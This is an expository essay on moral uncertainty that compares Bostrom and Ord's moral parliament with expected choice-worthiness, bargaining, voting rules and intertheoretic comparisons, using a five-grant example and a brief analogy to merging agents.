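# The Moral Parliament and the Merging of Agents: Bargaining Between Rival Value Systems in One Decision-Maker

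## One unsure mind and several merging agents

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what morality requires, as distinct from doubt about the facts. A donor may know how many patients a clinic would treat and how many hens a new law would free from cages, but still not know which to fund because she does not know how much a hen's suffering counts. Catholic theologians fought over such doubts in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits allowed an act if the principle in its favour was at least as probable as the principle against it. Philosophers returned to the subject only towards the end of the twentieth century, and sustained work began with Ted Lockhart's 2000 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.

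A similar problem arises when two agents want different things but could both gain by acting together, even if neither is unsure about anything. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, compared such agents to two corporations. Corporations that trade must haggle, enforce their contracts and miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. Corporations that merge avoid some of this, but have a lasting problem with managers and staff who pursue their own ends inside the larger firm. Dai thought that AI systems could avoid that problem by building a third system that pursues a weighted average of their goals, checking its design once during construction, and handing over all their information and assets to it. Dai also suggested that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent this way.

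Both problems involve reaching one decision from several value systems, where a value system is either a moral theory or an agent's set of goals. Both require deciding how much weight each value system gets, whether their verdicts fit on a common scale, and what rule combines them into a choice. An important difference is that an agent with its own resources can refuse to take part, which a moral theory in one person's head cannot do.

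### One grant, five candidates

Suppose there is only enough money to give a grant to one of five projects. Value system 1 counts only people, while value system 2 counts all animals.

| Grant | Value system 1 (weight 0.6) | Value system 2 (weight 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 0 |
| Vaccine for people and herds | 5 | 7 |
| Cage reform | 0 | 10 |
| Lesser animal campaign A | 0 | 9 |
| Lesser animal campaign B | 0 | 9 |

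The table can first be read as describing one donor who is torn between two moral theories. The weights are then her credences, the probabilities she gives to each theory being true. The numbers in each theory's column are choice-worthiness, meaning how strong the reasons for each grant are according to that theory.

Each column has its own units and an arbitrary zero point, like the zero on a thermometer. The clinic's 0 under value system 2 means that it ranks last of the five, not that treating sick people is worthless. Adding a hundred to every number in a column, or doubling them all, would leave the column describing the same theory, because the ratios between gaps would stay the same. Under value system 2, moving from the clinic to the vaccine is seven tenths as large an improvement as moving from the clinic to cage reform. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*,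 call this an interval scale. Many moral theories provide less information, since some rank the options with no measure of the gaps between them and others only sort acts into permitted and forbidden.

For an agent, the counterpart of choice-worthiness is utility, a set of numbers that represents its preferences, including those over lotteries. A lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with known probabilities. Preferences over lotteries give the numbers their meaning. For example, an agent whose utilities are those in the second column would be indifferent between the vaccine for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of cage reform and a 30% chance of the clinic.

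An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a partial cure scores 90, a full cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected utility of 90, and B and C have 0 each. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three drugs.

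A Pareto improvement is a change that is better for at least one value system and worse for none. Swapping either lesser campaign for cage reform is an example, since value system 2 gains a point and value system 1 loses nothing. The Pareto frontier consists of the options and lotteries from which no such improvement is possible. The clinic and cage reform are both on it, because any move away from the clinic is worse for value system 1 and any move away from cage reform is worse for value system 2. The frontier therefore rules out some wasteful choices but doesn't help with the contested ones. The two lesser campaigns are not on the frontier, but they stay on the list because some ways of rescaling theories depend on every option, including those nobody would pick.

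### Following one theory, or averaging them all

The simplest rule for a person in moral doubt is to follow her favourite theory, the one in which she has the highest credence. Our donor gives 0.6 to value system 1, so she funds the clinic. Under this rule, she never has to compare the stakes under one theory with the stakes under another.

The main problem with following one's favourite theory is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. She finds ten versions of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each gets 9% and egoism becomes the favourite. The rule may then require an act that she is 90% sure is wrong, when another act is available that she is 90% sure is permissible. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule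 in 2014, proposed treating two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. But small differences in how much weight to give the badly off would still produce dozens of separate theories, and someone might have to follow a theory with 2% of her credence over theories that together have 98% and agree on the case at hand. Gustafsson gave up the rule in 2022 because, over a series of choices, it can recommend a sequence that is worse in expectation, according to every theory the person takes seriously, than another sequence she could have chosen.

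The favourite-theory rule also ignores stakes. If an act is slightly better than its alternative under a theory with 51% credence but an atrocity under one with 49%, the rule still recommends the act. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible solves the counting problem but still ignores stakes.

Maximising expected choice-worthiness, or MEC, takes the stakes into account by treating moral doubt as Jill treats her doubt about the drugs:

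expected choice-worthiness of option A = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

Here p₁ is the credence in the first theory, CW₁(A) is how choice-worthy A is according to that theory, and so on for the other theories. The person picks an option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC for cases where theories supply interval scales and share a unit. In one of their examples, Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Given the whole vial, Anne would reach a welfare of 50 and Charlotte would reach 100. If Susan splits it, each reaches 49. She is evenly divided between the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's. Giving everything to Anne scores 50 on both views. Giving everything to Charlotte scores 0 or 100, which averages 50. Splitting the vial scores 49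 or 98, which averages 73.5. Under MEC, Susan should therefore split the vial, which seems sensible even though it is the one option that is slightly wrong on both views. A rule that always follows one of the theories, such as the favourite-theory rule, could never lead her to split it.

Susan's two theories share a unit because both count Anne's welfare at the same rate, but the donor's theories don't. If the donor takes her numbers at face value, the clinic scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the vaccine scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8, and cage reform scores 0.4 × 10 = 4. The clinic wins by 0.2. That lead means very little as it stands, because doubling every number in the second column would describe value system 2 just as faithfully. It is hard to say whether anything fixes the exchange rate between two such theories.

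Apart from the missing common unit, the main complaint of MEC's critics is fanaticism. A theory with tiny credence can determine the decision if the stakes on that theory are enormous. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any animal, even an insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Suppose a driver gives this theory one chance in ten thousand, and a long summer drive kills 20,000 insects. In expectation, the drive is then as bad as killing two people. Hardly anyone thinks so small a doubt should rule out the drive. Unlike the favourite-theory rule, which ignores stakes, MEC seems to depend on little else once they are large enough.

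The same table can also describe two agents about to merge. The columns are then their utilities, and the weights 0.6 and 0.4 are the shares of influence they have agreed on, rather than probabilities of being right. The first agent may have the larger share because it brings more money, for example. A successor that maximises the weighted sum does the same arithmetic as the donor, gets 6, 5.8 and 4, and funds the clinic. For the donor, this is one reasonable answer among several. But the second agent would be handing over everything it owned for the worst result on the list, so it would want to know the alternatives before agreeing to merge.

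### Whether moral doubt should count at all

Some philosophers think the donor's problem is not a real one. *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) argues that what a person should do usually depends on the true morality and her beliefs about ordinary facts, not on her moral beliefs. Harman's main argument is that someone wholly convinced of a false moral view deserves blame for following it. If moral credences settled what people should do, that person would be acting as she should and would deserve no blame.

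In one of Harman's cases, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he has already taught her twin brother. He has recently been listening to speeches claiming that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, and he is now 10% persuaded. If the wrong would be grave enough, a rule like MEC requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused.

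Brian Weatherson objects to the motive behind hedging between moral theories. He thinks a good person cares about her friends, honesty and other people's pain, whereas someone who hedges seems to care about being in the right, whatever that turns out to involve. Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, rejects MEC as unworkable and doubts that any interesting sense of "ought" depends on moral uncertainty. He points out that moral facts are accessible in principle, while facts about the world may be beyond anyone's reach.

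The replies begin with cases in which ignoring moral doubt looks careless. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Jane would enjoy the foie gras and the risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably does not matter morally, but she is not sure. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on none, so it is hard to deny that ordering the foie gras would be some kind of mistake. MacAskill and colleagues also hold that a conscientious person can be motivated both by concern for other people's pain and by concern for whether she is acting rightly. Sepielli (2016) adds that a person's motives are irrelevant to which act is appropriate.

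Sepielli's *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* responds to Harman by focusing on the credences a person ought to have given her evidence, rather than the ones she actually has. This helps with Bob's case, at least if a few speeches are poor evidence that women should not drive. It does not settle the harder case of a person whose evidence really does mislead her, where the dispute depends on whether an honest moral mistake can ever excuse someone. Harman defends the claim that it cannot but does not try to prove it.

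Hedden's point about access seems weaker. The thousandth digit of π is also accessible in principle, but a person who has not worked it out would be right to pay no more than ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. MacAskill and colleagues use that bet to show that expected value still makes sense when the truth could not have been otherwise. They also describe a woman who is unsure whether chickens are persons, and who cannot tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what it takes to be a person. If moral doubt did not count, she would have to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. This is the best of the replies, because much real doubt about animals is mixed in this way.

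None of the objections applies to the merging agents, because their goals differ whether or not any moral theory is true, and they need terms that both can accept.

### The parliament as a metaphor

The idea of a moral parliament came out of dissatisfaction with the rules for how one morally unsure person should decide. Nick Bostrom conceived it in 2006, as Newberry and Ord record, and developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord. The first public sketch was a blog post on New Year's Day 2009. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009) begins by pointing out that many moral theories reject the rule that one should always maximise expected utility, which makes it hard to handle moral doubt by that rule. Even two theories that judge acts only by their consequences are hard to combine. Creating a person who is happy, but less happy than the people already there, might raise total happiness by 5 units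 and lower average happiness by 2. It is unclear how someone divided between total and average utilitarianism should combine those two figures.

Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Even a small group of delegates can win on the issues their theory treats as most important by giving up influence on the rest. In Bostrom's example, someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism might donate part of their income to research on existential risks, the dangers that threaten humanity's whole future, and otherwise live entirely for themselves. Under the favourite-theory rule, they would keep all their income. Under MEC, they might give nearly all of it away, depending on how the two theories' stakes compared.

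Bostrom calls the parliament "a kind of metaphor" that is not literally correct and is somewhat underspecified, and he ends his post by asking readers for improvements. Newberry and Ord gave a formal account twelve years later, but they still presented the parliament as a family of possible solutions, because the picture of delegates in a chamber does not specify how they vote or who decides what they vote on.

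## Seats, negotiation and voting in a moral parliament

Newberry and Ord tentatively propose a specific procedure to fill these gaps. As in Bostrom's sketch, each theory gets seats in proportion to the person's credence in it. In the simplest case, each percentage point of credence gives a theory one delegate in a chamber of 100, and someone whose credences include fractions of a percent can imagine a larger chamber. The delegates then negotiate. They may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this proportional chances voting.

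They leave the choice of motions to common sense. A person should convene her parliament when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are reasonably clear.

The negotiation needs rules, because a delegate who can propose new options could propose something the other side dreads just to win concessions for dropping it. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a group discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a comment in which Bostrom says that delegates should not engage in blackmail, but that he and Ord have not fully specified this.

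### Why a majority has to bargain

Suppose the donor with five possible grants convenes a parliament of 60 delegates for value system 1 and 40 for value system 2. If the option with the most votes won, system 1's delegates could fund the clinic and ignore the other 40. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, measure a group's power by the chance of winning that it can guarantee to an option of its choice. By this measure, any group with more than half the votes has all the power under plurality voting and several other common methods. If one ballot drawn at random decides instead, the 60 delegates can guarantee the clinic only a 60% chance, and the other 40 can guarantee cage reform a 40% chance.

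The lottery also lets the two sides trade ballots. With no deal, system 1 has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and system 2 has 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is the random dictator point, the expected result of letting each value system choose alone with probability equal to its weight. The vaccine scores 5 for system 1 and 7 for system 2. Each system 1 delegate who switches from the clinic to the vaccine lowers system 1's expected score by 0.05 points and raises system 2's by 0.07. Each system 2 delegate who switches from cage reform to the vaccine lowers system 2's expected score by 0.03 points and raises system 1's by 0.05. If 30 system 1 delegates and all 40 system 2 delegates switch, the clinic has 30 ballots and the vaccine 70, and the expected scores rise to 6.5 for system 1 and 4.9 for system 2.

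Newberry and Ord point out that every ballot shifts the odds, so even a large majority has a reason to negotiate with a small minority. If system 2 had only 10 delegates, the scores without a deal would be 9 and 1. If system 1's delegates moved 7 ballots to the vaccine in return for all 10 of system 2's, the scores would rise to 9.15 and 1.19.

But each switch benefits only the other side, which makes it tempting to break a deal.

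| Ballots | System 1's expected score | System 2's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal: 60 clinic, 40 cage reform | 6 | 4 |
| Both keep the deal: 30 clinic, 70 vaccine | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| System 1 breaks it: 60 clinic, 40 vaccine | 8 | 2.8 |
| System 2 breaks it: 30 clinic, 30 vaccine, 40 cage reform | 4.5 | 6.1 |

Each side does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other side does. If both break it, they end up back at 6 and 4. Under the lottery, delegates therefore gain from compromise only if they can bind themselves to the deal.

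Heitzig and colleagues find the same weakness in real voting rules. If one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome, voters have no incentive to name a compromise, even one that everybody ranks second. They also consider a rule that lets voters approve several options and picks the most widely approved option on the drawn ballot. A faction can then stop approving a popular compromise, get its favourite when one of its own ballots is drawn, and still get the compromise when someone else's is. They propose letting voters approve a compromise on the condition that enough others approve it too. In a moral parliament the delegates are imaginary, so the person imagining them can stipulate that they keep their promises.

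### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord test their proposal on a case called Kira's Dinner, in which Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least, but the pie is bad for pigs and the linguine is bad for clams. She divides her credence among four moral views. Human Welfare counts only people. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs, but treats clams' welfare as negligible. Animal Welfare counts people, pigs and clams. No Pork forbids eating pork and has no objection to the other dishes.

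| View | Delegates | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | Curry |
| No Pork | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine (50%, against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry). MEC gives no definite answer without numbers, but Newberry and Ord think it would probably favour the curry, since the stakes look much higher where pigs, clams or an absolute prohibition are involved than where only one person's enjoyment of a meal is.

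They think the parliament would probably choose the curry too. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and want to bargain ballots away from it. The ten from Animal Welfare also want to bargain ballots away from the linguine. Few delegates rank the curry first, but nobody strongly objects to it.

This is a reasonable guess about how the talks would go, but the delegates could also plausibly settle on the linguine. The 50 delegates from Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork can all vote for it without giving anything up. It is also the second choice of Human Welfare's 40 delegates, who rank the curry last, so it is the natural offer to make them in return for abandoning the pie. To get the curry, Animal Welfare's 10 delegates would have to win over Vertebrate Welfare's 30, who would lose only a little of Kira's enjoyment by switching but have no reason to switch without getting something in return.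 Animal Welfare's delegates already vote against the pie, so they have little to offer at this dinner, though they could promise support on another question if the parliament has one before it.

Newberry and Ord suggest that a parliament may be easier to use than MEC, because a person can imagine the negotiation without putting numbers on each theory's stakes. Kira's Dinner makes this doubtful, because without those numbers two people could imagine the same four groups of delegates and choose different dinners.

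### Splitting a theory into variants

The parliament handles the problem of how to count theories much better than the favourite-theory rule does. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) describes Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism, on which she should kill one person to save ten, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. If she splits utilitarianism into two variants with 30% each, the favourite-theory rule switches from killing the one to letting the ten die, even though she should kill according to both variants.

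If utilitarianism is split into two identical theories, its 60 delegates in a moral parliament become two groups of 30. The groups still have 60 votes between them and want the same thing, so utilitarianism loses no seats or influence. This assumes that the two groups bargain as well apart as they would together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show that the assumption holds under Nash's bargaining rule, where two identical copies of a theory have the same weight as one theory with their combined credence.

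Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives up the favourite-theory rule but does not think this objection refutes it. Gustafsson argues that the objection must rely on one of two ideas. The first is that a person should do whatever is most likely to be right, which leads to circular preferences. The second is that the variants belong together, in which case there is a principled way to count theories and the favourite-theory rule can use it. The second idea does not threaten the parliament, because nobody has to decide which delegates belong to the same party. The first is more worrying, because a parliament that counts ballots also produces circular preferences.

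### Other methods as parliaments

Newberry and Ord point out that changing the parliament's rules can reproduce the older methods. The favourite-theory rule is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. It is the only one of these parliaments that needs to sort delegates into parties, which is why splitting a theory can affect the outcome.

Choosing the option most likely to be permissible corresponds to approval voting, in which each delegate may approve as many options as she likes. In Kira's Dinner, the linguine gets 50 approvals, the pie 40 and the curry 30. Newberry and Ord add the condition that delegates do not vote strategically or make deals.

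MEC corresponds to range voting, in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. If we take the donor's numbers at face value, the totals are her expected scores times 100: 600 for the clinic, 580 for the vaccine and 400 for cage reform. The problem of comparing stakes across theories becomes the problem of deciding which scores to allow. The rules might require delegates to report honestly on a common scale, or to give their worst option 0 and their best 1.

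A ban on strategic voting is essential here. System 2's delegates could raise their score for the vaccine from 7 to 10, giving it a total of 700, enough to beat the clinic. System 1's delegates could then cut their own score for it from 5 to 0, lowering the total to 400. Heitzig and colleagues note that strategic voters under range voting almost never have a reason to use anything but the top and bottom scores, and that a majority can always make its favourite win.

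Newberry and Ord admit that if every method is some kind of parliament, the idea of a parliament may add little of substance. The new element in their own version is bargaining, which the parliaments that represent MEC and approval voting have to forbid. Their proposal therefore depends on whether bargaining leads to good decisions.

### Expecting a lottery, counting by plurality

Under proportional chances voting, the lottery will occasionally pick an option that almost every delegate opposes. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord suggest letting the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most ballots. Real politicians would soon notice the trick, but imaginary delegates know only what the decision-maker stipulates. Newberry and Ord say that their method keeps the incentive to compromise and the protection against a tyrannical majority,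 while removing the risk of a freak result.

The five grants show that it doesn't keep both. System 1's delegates agreed to 30 ballots for the clinic and 70 for the vaccine because this would raise their expected score from 6 to 6.5. The plurality count then picks the vaccine for certain, so system 1 gets 5, which is less than its delegates expected without a deal. Without the deal, the plurality count would have picked the clinic by 60 ballots to 40, and system 1 would have got 10.

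A different deal would not avoid this result. If the ballots go only to the clinic and the vaccine, both sides gain from a deal when the clinic has between 21 and 42 of them. The vaccine has a majority throughout that range, so system 1 always ends up with 5.

The trick can hurt the minority instead. When system 2 had only 10 delegates, they stopped voting for cage reform and raised their expected score from 1 to 1.19. The clinic then had 83 ballots and the vaccine had 17, so a plurality count funds the clinic and system 2 gets nothing.

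A defender could reply that the delegates are imaginary, so nobody owes them a fair deal. What matters is whether the donor makes a sensible choice, and the vaccine may well be one. This seems right, but the case for the parliament was that it picks what the theories' representatives would agree to. System 1's delegates would not have agreed to the vaccine if they had known how the count worked, so the donor would need some other reason to think the vaccine is the right choice.

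The trick also doesn't help a minority when there are only two options. One contributor to the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* imagines a single decision in which A is slightly better than B according to a theory with just over half the credence, and vastly worse according to the other theory. There is no third option to settle on and no other vote to trade, so A gets the most votes and wins. Under a real lottery, B would have had almost an even chance. Greaves's slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, give a similar case. Someone is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. No deal is better for both sides than a 90% chance of eating meat, so bargaining under Nash's rule ends there, whereas under MEC, refraining would probably be the better choice.

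Newberry and Ord say their parliament is "somewhat sensitive" to stakes, which is accurate when delegates have compromises or other votes to trade. When there are only two options and nothing to trade, stakes don't affect the outcome of a plurality count, just as they don't under the favourite-theory rule. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion suggested adding dummy motions that would never take effect, so that the delegates who care most would have something to trade. This would require deceiving the delegates a second time, and the contributor called it "quite ugly".

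Actually holding the lottery would avoid all this. The donor would have a 30% chance of funding the clinic and a 70% chance of funding the vaccine, and both sides would get what they bargained for in expectation. But chance would then decide where her money goes, which is what Newberry and Ord were trying to avoid.

### Compromises below the line

Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better than MEC at finding compromises. In their example, one theory rates option A highly and option B as barely conscionable, while a second theory does the reverse. They find it intuitive that neither option will do, and that a middling option would be more appropriate if there were one. They draw a graph with one theory's scores on each axis and a straight line from A to B. MEC can never recommend an option below that line, but they say some kinds of parliament could.

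They are right about MEC. Suppose the donor's vaccine were weaker and scored 4 for system 1 and 5 for system 2. It would then lie just below the line from the clinic to cage reform, where the two scores always add up to 10. A lottery with a 45% chance of the clinic and a 55% chance of cage reform has expected scores of 4.5 and 5.5, so its weighted total is higher than the weaker vaccine's, whatever weights the donor uses. The lottery's total is an average of the totals for the clinic and cage reform, so at least one of those two must also have a higher total than the weaker vaccine.

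The same lottery is a problem for the parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that each theory ranks lotteries by their expected choice-worthiness, and that any lottery over the available options is itself available. Delegates who had agreed on the weaker vaccine could then all do better by casting 45 ballots for the clinic and 55 for cage reform. Even if they overlooked this deal, at least one side would reject the vaccine. If the talks fail, the ballots for the two extremes already form a lottery on the line between them, and any option below that line is worse for at least one side than that lottery. Here system 1 would get 6 without a deal, so its delegates would refuse an option that gave them 4.

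Newberry and Ord's claim could survive if some theories rank lotteries differently. On a theory with an absolute prohibition, a 50% chance of the forbidden act might be almost as bad as the act itself. Its delegates would then prefer a guaranteed middling option to that gamble. But preferences over lotteries usually give the numbers on the graph their meaning. Without them, we would need another way to measure the gaps between options before we could say which ones lie below the line.

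The intuition behind the claim probably comes from thinking about how a lottery ends. A coin toss between A and B always results in A or B, and either result is barely acceptable under one of the theories. If this is a good reason to avoid the coin toss, then that theory should not rank lotteries by their expected value.

Compromises above the line, such as the original vaccine with its scores of 5 and 7, are easier to defend. Newberry and Ord say that MEC recommends such options only for a narrow range of credences and exchange rates between theories. The range is fairly wide for the donor, who under MEC should choose the vaccine whenever a point on system 2's scale is worth between about 1.07 and 2.5 points on system 1's.

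### Voting cycles

Newberry and Ord think the most serious theoretical defect of their proposal is one it inherits from voting. Suppose a person divides her credence equally among three theories, which rank three options as follows.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

If only A and B are available, theories 1 and 3 favour A, so A wins with two thirds of the delegates. Between B and C, theories 1 and 2 favour B. Between C and A, theories 2 and 3 favour C. The parliament therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Bargaining does not help, because delegates who face just two options have no compromise to offer.

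Such preferences can lose a person money. Say she has committed a grant to A and can change her mind for a small fee. Her parliament prefers C to A, so she pays to switch to C. It prefers B to C, so she pays again, and then it prefers A to B, so she pays a third time. She is back where she started with less money to give away, which is presumably worse according to all three theories. If the parliament held a real lottery, each switch would have a two-in-three chance, and she could still go round in a circle. The delegates could avoid the loss by settling the whole series of choices in one bargain, but the more choices they settle together, the harder it is to work out what they would decide.

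Newberry and Ord think that intransitivity of this kind is "almost a necessary price" for avoiding fanaticism. They rely on Nick Beckstead's 2013 proof that any way of choosing under uncertainty about facts must be reckless, timid or intransitive. Under a reckless method, tiny chances of vast payoffs decide everything. Under a timid one, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe it, sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for even a tiny drop in its probability.

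Timid methods are an exception because they avoid both fanaticism and cycles. The favourite-theory rule is an extreme case. Its rankings are cyclic only if the favourite theory's are, but no gain on a less probable theory, however large, can outweigh the smallest loss on the favourite. Newberry and Ord suggest that less extreme timid methods may be worth exploring for moral uncertainty.

Beckstead's result also doesn't explain why the parliament has to fail in such an ordinary case, where none of the three theories has a tiny credence or needs to say that the stakes are enormous. The cycle arises because each delegate's ballot counts the same, however much she cares about the choice between A and B. MEC avoids cycles by giving each option a single total, so if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's is also higher than C's. But the person can calculate those totals only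 after deciding how much a point on one theory's scale is worth on another's.

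## Whether the stakes of rival theories can be compared

Doubling every number in a theory's column does not alter the theory, but it can change the donor's decision. The table shows her expected scores if she leaves value system 2's column unchanged, doubles it or triples it.

| Grant | Original column | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Vaccine | 5.8 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Cage reform | 4 | 8 | 12 |
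| Each lesser campaign | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 |

Under MEC, whether she funds the clinic, the vaccine or cage reform depends on which column she happened to write down. The zero point doesn't affect her choice, because adding 100 to every number in the column would raise all five totals by 40 and leave their order unchanged. So MEC requires her to know whether a gap between two grants matters more on one theory than on the other. A claim that it does is an intertheoretic comparison. She doesn't need to know how good a grant is on one theory compared with another. *making decisions under moral uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two theories as comparable if there is a consistent, non-arbitrary exchange rate between their units.

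An exchange rate between the stakes of two theories can be hard to find even when the theories are closely related. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, consider a policy that would quadruple the population and halve average wellbeing. Total wellbeing would double, so rejecting the policy is wrong according to total utilitarianism, while adopting it is wrong according to average utilitarianism. Both theories are about human happiness, yet it is not obvious which mistake would be worse.

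In Hedden's numerical version of the case, the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion. If everyone starts with a happiness of 1, the average falls by 0.5 and the total rises by 6 billion. If a point of average happiness counts the same as a point of total happiness, MEC recommends the policy to anyone who assigns total utilitarianism a probability above about 1 in 12 billion, a result Hedden calls crazy.

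A natural repair is to make the theories agree about the value of helping one existing person. In a world of 6 billion, making one person happier by a point raises the average by a six-billionth of a point, so a point of average happiness should count as much as 6 billion points of total happiness. The policy's loss on the average theory is then 3 billion and its gain on the total theory is 6 billion, so someone evenly divided between the theories should adopt it. But the policy would raise the population to 24 billion. If she matches the theories at that size instead, the loss is 12 billion and she should reject the policy. MacAskill and colleagues concede that it is hard to see how anyone could choose one population size without being arbitrary.

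### The case for scepticism

Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that each moral system offers "a way of viewing reality" and that these views cannot be directly compared. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) quote him in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* and give the example of absolutist deontology, which contains only permissions and prohibitions, and scalar utilitarianism, which contains only better and worse outcomes. They find it implausible that both theories place acts on one scale. John Broome thinks that most theories of value are incomparable and that expected value can therefore seldom help with uncertainty about value. Gustafsson and Torpman held that comparisons are never possible and took this as a strong reason to reject MEC. Gustafsson's later retreat from the favourite-theory rule concerned series of choices, so it doesn't answer their objection to MEC.

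The most general argument for scepticism is that a theory's ranking of lotteries fixes the relative sizes of its differences in value but not the unit they are measured in. If a theory consists only of its ranking, nothing else could fix that unit.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, separates two difficulties that often appear together. In the Reference Problem, theories measure different things, such as welfare and respect for rights. In the Scale Problem, theories lack a common unit even when they measure the same thing. For example, someone might be certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but unsure how much more. Each version of the view would measure the same thing in its own arbitrary unit. Average and total utilitarianism seem to be in a similar position, which suggests that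 a common subject matter is not enough to make the stakes of two theories comparable.

### Comparing theories by their shared content

The sceptics' argument seems to rule out too much, because some comparisons look easy. If Peter Singer is right about what people owe to the distant poor, failing to give is a more serious wrong than if he is mistaken. MacAskill and colleagues point out that these two views differ on one moral issue, so it is natural to keep the stakes of everything else fixed. They say the same of two utilitarians who agree about people but disagree about whether animals count, so Susan's two views of the chimpanzee could share a unit.

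Shared content of this kind could give the donor an exchange rate. Suppose value system 2 counts patients exactly as value system 1 does, and counts other animals as well. The clinic then does 10 points of good according to both. Its zero in the original table only meant that it ranked last, so she can add 10 to every score in that column. She then has to judge how much good cage reform does according to value system 2, measured in benefits to patients. If it does twice as much good as the clinic, it scores 20, the gap is 10 as in the original column, and the clinic wins narrowly. If it does three times as much, the gap is 20 and she should fund the vaccine. If it does more than three and a half times as much, she should fund cage reform. She is now comparing benefits to hens and patients within a single theory, which is still hard but is a kind of moral question she already knows how to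 think about.

In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* (2018), Tarsney makes the modest proposal that theories are comparable if they share strong enough principles, even if theories as far apart as Kantianism and utilitarianism are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does. She can treat a unit of welfare as worth the same whether or not beauty has value.

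Philosophers have found it difficult to say exactly when two theories share content. Jacob Ross and Sepielli suggested looking for choices on which the theories agree. On Sepielli's early version, if two theories agree about the ratio between two gaps in value, those gaps are equal across the theories. MacAskill and colleagues show that this gives inconsistent exchange rates between the theories. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and a rescue would give each of them nine more years. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving Betty matters as much as saving Annie. If the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, saving Annie is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian, a rate of one to nine. If both women were 64, saving Annie would be worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian, a rate of about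 one to 16.5. Sepielli withdrew the proposal because of this objection.

Tarsney's version avoids the problem by matching categories of reasons, such as reasons to promote welfare, but a chain of these matches can lead to a contradiction. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good keeps its value across theories, a unit of pleasure is worth twice itself. Tarsney replies that a good keeps its value only other things being equal, and that this person needs some belief that explains where its value changes. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes what the sceptic denies, that the person must have beliefs about such comparisons. The objection seems fair against a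 thoroughgoing sceptic, but it matters less to someone like the donor, who believes that a patient's recovery is worth the same whether or not hens count.

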